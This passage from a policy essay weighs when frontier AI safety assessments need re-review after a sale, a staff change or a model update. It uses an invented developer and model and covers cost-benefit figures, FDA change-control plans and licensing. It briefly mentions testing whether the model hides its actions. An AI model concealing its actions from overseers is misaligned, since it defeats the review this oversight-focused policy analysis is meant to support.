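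| Chance that the change broke the assessment | Net gain from a scoped review ($m) | Net gain from a full review ($m) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −2.6 | −14.5 | Notification alone |
| 2% | 5 | −5 | Scoped review |
| 5% | 17 | 10 | Scoped review |
| 20% | 77 | 85 | Full review |

At 5%, a full review is better than nothing but still the wrong choice, because the extra $12 million buys only ten more percentage points of protection.

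A rule should require reviews on set dates as well as after particular events, partly because small changes can together justify a review that none would justify alone. Using the same numbers, suppose Larkfield makes 50 small updates in a year, and each has a 0.1% chance of breaking the assessment. A scoped review of every update would cost $150 million and save about $20 million. But the chance that at least one update breaks the assessment is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%, so one scoped review at the end of the year would be worth about $16.5 million after its cost. Some failures would happen before that review, but even if it averted only half as many as a prompt one, it would still be worth nearly $7 million.

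### Why the numbers are uncertain

Nobody has good figures for frontier AI to put into this calculation. Outsiders know of a few updates that went badly wrong, such as the one to GPT-4o, but they don't know how many updates developers made in total. Three bad updates out of 300 would make p 1%, which justifies a scoped review, but three out of 3,000 would make it 0.1%, which is too low to justify one. Resignations and sales are rarer than updates, so the figures for them are even weaker.

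The size of the loss is also uncertain. An insurer can average the losses from thousands of house fires, but there is no comparable record of disasters involving frontier models. The shares of failures that reviews would prevent are guesses too, since nobody has run a trial comparing reviewed and unreviewed changes.

People who favour review argue for caution. If a failure would cost $10 billion, both thresholds fall by a factor of ten. A scoped review is then worthwhile from 0.075% and a full one from 1.2%, which would cover many ordinary changes. They add that not knowing p is no reason to assume it is small.

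Opponents can use the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion. If the loss is $100 million, a scoped review is worth its cost only if p is at least 7.5%, and a full review is never the best choice. They also point out that the cost of reviews is fairly certain while the benefit is speculative, and that a regulator can justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough disaster.

Both sides have reason to want better data. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that the chief task of frontier AI regulation, for now, is arguably to help society reduce its uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Regulators could start by requiring notice of every change of owner, head of safety or model version, and recording whether later checks found the old assessment still sound. Settling the matter this way would take a long time. To be 95%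 confident that p, the chance that a change breaks the assessment, was below 0.75%, reviewers would need to examine about 400 similar changes and find no broken assessment. At $3 million each, those reviews would cost $1.2 billion, so most of the evidence would have to come from cheaper checks such as automated tests.

For now, a scoped review seems the most sensible default when a change plausibly affects something the report relies on. If the loss is $1 billion, a scoped review is the best choice for any p between 0.75% and 12%, so a regulator can be wrong about p by a factor of ten and still often choose correctly.

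### Approving changes in advance

A regulator can avoid many repeat reviews by approving a type of change before the developer makes it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. Normally, a manufacturer needs new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer can include a plan for future changes in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

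A plan, which is optional, has three parts. They describe each change, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce it, and assess its benefits and risks. FDA officials explained in a webinar on the guidance, *Final Guidance* (2025), that the assessment must compare each changed version with the original device and consider all the changes together. The FDA wants only a limited number of changes, each specific enough to test, and they must keep the device within its intended use.

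The officials gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the software to work faster, provided its accuracy stays above a set level. The retrained software processes images 20% faster, and tests show equivalent accuracy, so the manufacturer can release it after documenting the change. The manufacturer then wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug. The plan doesn't cover doses, and the change could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to apply again. If the retrained software had failed the accuracy test, the manufacturer would also have had to reconsider whether to apply.

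Larkfield could write a similar plan for retraining Heron each month on customers' conversations, though the plan would not cover new tools. It might allow a release if the filter still stops at least 97% of a fresh set of attacks, Heron scores no higher on automated biology tests than the version Larkfield last fully assessed, and 3,000 test runs show no sign of hidden actions. An outside reviewer would approve the plan once and then check a sample of releases.

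This is harder for Heron than for a cancer detector. A detector's accuracy largely shows whether it still does its one job, but narrow training could change how Heron behaves in unrelated conversations. Larkfield's plan would therefore need some open-ended testing by people who don't know what changed. Even then, it would give less assurance than the FDA's plans.

The idea may work better for staff. Larkfield could name a deputy head of safety in its original assessment, and the reviewer could confirm that the deputy knows the job and could stop a release. If the head left, the deputy could take over without a new review.

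### Before or after the change

Reviewing a change before it happens can prevent harm, though more evidence is available afterwards. It makes sense to review first when a developer can't undo the change. If Larkfield plans to publish Heron's weights, a review the following month is nearly useless, because thousands of people may have copied them by then. Updates are easier to reverse, but a bad one can reach millions of customers within hours, so short tests should come before release and longer ones can follow.

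When the owner changes, the main check should usually come after the purchase, perhaps six months later. Marlow should still give notice before it completes the purchase, so that the reviewer can ask who will control releases and budgets. A resignation can't be delayed for a review, so the reviewer should check the successor's authority within days.

During the review, the old assessment could lapse, remain fully valid or stand provisionally. If it lapsed, Larkfield would have to withdraw a model that may be safe, and one employee could shut down a product by resigning. If it remained fully valid, Larkfield would have no reason to hurry. A provisional assessment is usually better, with a public note that a review is under way, much like the labels on inherited care home ratings. Larkfield could keep running the existing version but could not loosen safeguards, add tools or cut the safety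 staff.

The rule also has to cover what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Automatic approval, which buyers of British lenders get if the regulator doesn't decide in time, can let through changes that nobody has examined, while an open-ended wait penalizes the developer for the reviewer's delay. For an update, a reasonable compromise is to let a small group of customers use it after the deadline while the rest keep the old version. Developers should be able to release urgent security fixes immediately and have them checked afterwards.

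### Who should do the reviewing

The developer's own staff can review a change fastest, but their employer wants a particular answer. Outside evaluators are more independent, although in Illinois the developer will choose and pay them. Governments can require answers but lack experts. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a "dearth of technical expertise" in government, and the Cato Institute calls existing government institutions poorly equipped to evaluate risks from frontier models.

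The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter urged the Commission in 2025 to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the AI Act to 200. They had assumed that the strictest rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, so they evidently thought even a few companies would need many supervisors.

The number of reviewers a rule requires depends heavily on the scope of each review. If ten developers each made one change a month that needed outside review, there would be 120 reviews a year. That would take 40 full-time reviewers if each review took four person-months, as the external review of Google's safety case did, but only five if each took half a person-month. Neither figure includes new laboratory tests.

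*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so 40 reviewers would cost about $40 million. The industry can afford that, but finding 40 people who understand frontier models and have no stake in the companies that build them would be harder.

Thomas proposes a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. Developers would have to join, and the body's own staff would examine them throughout a model's life. A levy on computing providers would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. The body would also license the safety officers who sign off evaluations at each developer. Licensing would help with revalidation because it would be easy to identify a developer that had lost its last licensed officer.

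Dean Ball has also proposed that the government license private reviewers and renew those licences periodically. Under the plan, as *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes it, the government would place few restrictions on how the reviewers work. This could bring in skilled people quickly, but if developers can choose their reviewer, the strictest reviewers may lose business.

For most changes, splitting the work between the developer and an outside reviewer would save scarce expertise. The developer can run the automated tests, since it has the model and the computers. The reviewer can choose some of the tests, repeat a sample, and interview staff about who has the power to stop a release.

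### Three changes in one month

Suppose Marlow buys all of Larkfield's shares on 1 June. The head of safety resigns on 10 June, and a product manager takes over temporarily. Larkfield has retrained Heron on recent conversations, without adding any tools, and plans to release this as a minor update on 24 June. As before, the companies and their model are invented.

If this happened in 2028, Larkfield would have to renew its ownership statements in New York and Illinois. It would need a new transparency report only if the update counted as substantial under Larkfield's own definition, and its Illinois auditor might not return until January.

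Together, the three changes mean that a product manager with a new boss will decide whether the update is safe, though each change looks fairly harmless on its own. Suppose the sale has a 2% chance of invalidating the assessment, the resignation 3% and the update 1%. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one change invalidates it is 1 − 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 5.9%. They probably aren't independent here, because a temporary safety head who wants to please the new owner is more likely to miss a problem with the update.

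On the earlier figures, a single $3 million scoped review of all three changes would have a net gain of about $20.6 million, compared with about $14.5 million for a full review. Three separate reviews would cost $6 million more than the single scoped review, and each might miss how the changes interact.

| Claim in Heron's old report | What carries over | What to re-check | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
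| It gave useful help on three of twelve laboratory tasks | The result for the old version | Automated biology tests on both versions, and the laboratory tasks only if the new version scores higher | Larkfield's testers, with an outside evaluator repeating a sample |
| It never hid its actions in 400 runs | The result for the old version | New runs on both versions, including unfamiliar situations | Larkfield's testers, using some situations that the evaluator chose |
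| The filter stops 98% of attacks | The filter's design and the old test materials | Fresh attacks on both versions | The outside evaluator |
| Nine analysts review flagged accounts within a day | Nothing, until Marlow confirms the budget | Staff numbers and a sample of recent cases, in June and again in December | An independent auditor |
| The head of safety can stop a release | Nothing, because the holder has changed | Separate interviews with the chief executive and the temporary head, and a record of any release they delayed | An independent auditor |
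| Customers use Heron only through the website, with no laboratory equipment | The restriction, if Marlow confirms it in writing | Marlow's product plans, and any later change to them | The auditor, with the evaluator if the use changes |
| The risk is acceptable | The reasoning that the other checks support | Whether the whole argument still holds | Someone outside product development, reporting to the board |

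Larkfield should first settle who can veto the release, because otherwise a bad test result on 23 June may make no difference. If the product manager can't refuse the chief executive, the board should give the veto to someone else before the release. The old version can stay in use in the meantime. If the tests go well, the update might be a week or two late, and the twelve laboratory tasks probably won't need repeating.

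### How a rule can fail

Companies can arrange deals to avoid a trigger, for example by licensing a model and hiring the engineers who built it, or by managing a company for a year before buying it. One warning sign is staff and decision-making moving to a new company while the official owner stays the same. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may also keep training just below a computing threshold, and that nobody has settled whether to count failed training runs or the computing used to generate training data. A cluster of models trained with slightly under 10^26 operations would be suspicious. Thomas would let the supervisor apply the rules to companies that had plainly arranged themselves to escape them.

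Backlogs are easier to spot if the regulator publishes the age of the oldest pending case and the share of applications it returns as incomplete. These figures are harder to manipulate than an average decision time.

A subtler failure is paper compliance, in which a company improves its documents but not the work they describe. Reviewers should worry if a report repeats last year's wording, if they never find a fault, or if the engineer named as responsible for a filter can't explain how it works. Legal risk can make this worse. Cooley warns that audit findings could become evidence in investigations or lawsuits, and advises companies to consider the role of legal privilege in audits. This advice is normal, but it may also lead safety staff to stop writing down their doubts.

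Some developers will delay updates to avoid a review. Releases would then be fewer but larger, and faults that engineers had already fixed would stay in the public version for longer. Regulators should track the time between finding a safety fault and releasing the fix. If that time grows after the rule takes effect, they need to create a faster route for fixes or approve more changes in advance.

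Where qualified reviewers are scarce, the same few people will do most of the reviews, and the reviews will get shorter as the number of changes rises. Reviewers may also start leaving to work for the companies they examine. A regulator that sees this happening should require reviews for fewer kinds of change, since twenty careful reviews are probably more useful than two hundred hurried ones.

### Licensing models or regulating companies

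Some proposals go beyond revalidation and would require a licence. An article in Lawfare describes separate licences for data centres, for developing a model and for deploying it. For example, Microsoft might need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI another to train a model there. The conditions of a licence could then specify which later changes need consent.

The campaign group ControlAI has proposed licences that also cover modified models. Approval would be automatic if a submission was substantially similar to an existing licence and involved no significant gain in capability. That would prevent many pointless reviews, but it could miss a change in a model's tendencies, as could the EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" route. Automatic approval should therefore also require tests of those tendencies.

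Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) criticises licensing as impractical and anti-competitive, and favours technical and behavioural standards enforced by a dedicated regulator. The worry about competition is reasonable, since a start-up may not survive a long application that an established company can afford.

The US government's actions in 2026 suggest a further danger. A June executive order set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models and, as Koonin (2026) notes, barred any reading of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Yet the Commerce Department then used export controls to make Anthropic disable its new Fable 5 model, according to Thomas, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. The government lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

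The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as involuntary licensing in practice. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made a similar complaint about a new framework that the government had not published. Supporters of licensing could reply that these cases justify a proper law, with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. But the cases also show how readily a government may block a model without those protections.

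Ball and Ramakrishnan would focus regulation on the company rather than the model. Their rules would cover any company that spent enough on AI research or computing, and regulators would look at its activities as a whole, including how it protects secrets and guards against sabotage by insiders. They don't specify how strict the duties should be. This approach suits changes of owner and staff, because a regulator that already supervises Larkfield as an organisation can ask who now runs safety without waiting for a new model. It also avoids some arguments about how to count training compute, which Ball and Ramakrishnan expect to become a worse guide to a model's abilities.

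Choosing which companies to cover is still difficult. Thomas agrees that companies should be supervised but would initially use a threshold of 10^26 operations. He also wants the rules to cover start-ups developing new models. A spending test could miss such start-ups. It could also miss an investment fund that bought Heron and did no research, unless its spending on running the model counted.

The usual objections to a body like FINRA are that the industry will capture it or that it will stifle innovation. Thomas would give independent members a majority on the board and let a government supervisor veto the body's rules, or write rules itself if the body failed to act. He also expects members to support enforcement because they want their rivals examined. After a sale, however, a competitor could demand a long review to slow the buyer down. Rivals on the board should therefore have no say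 in when an event-based review starts or how long it lasts.
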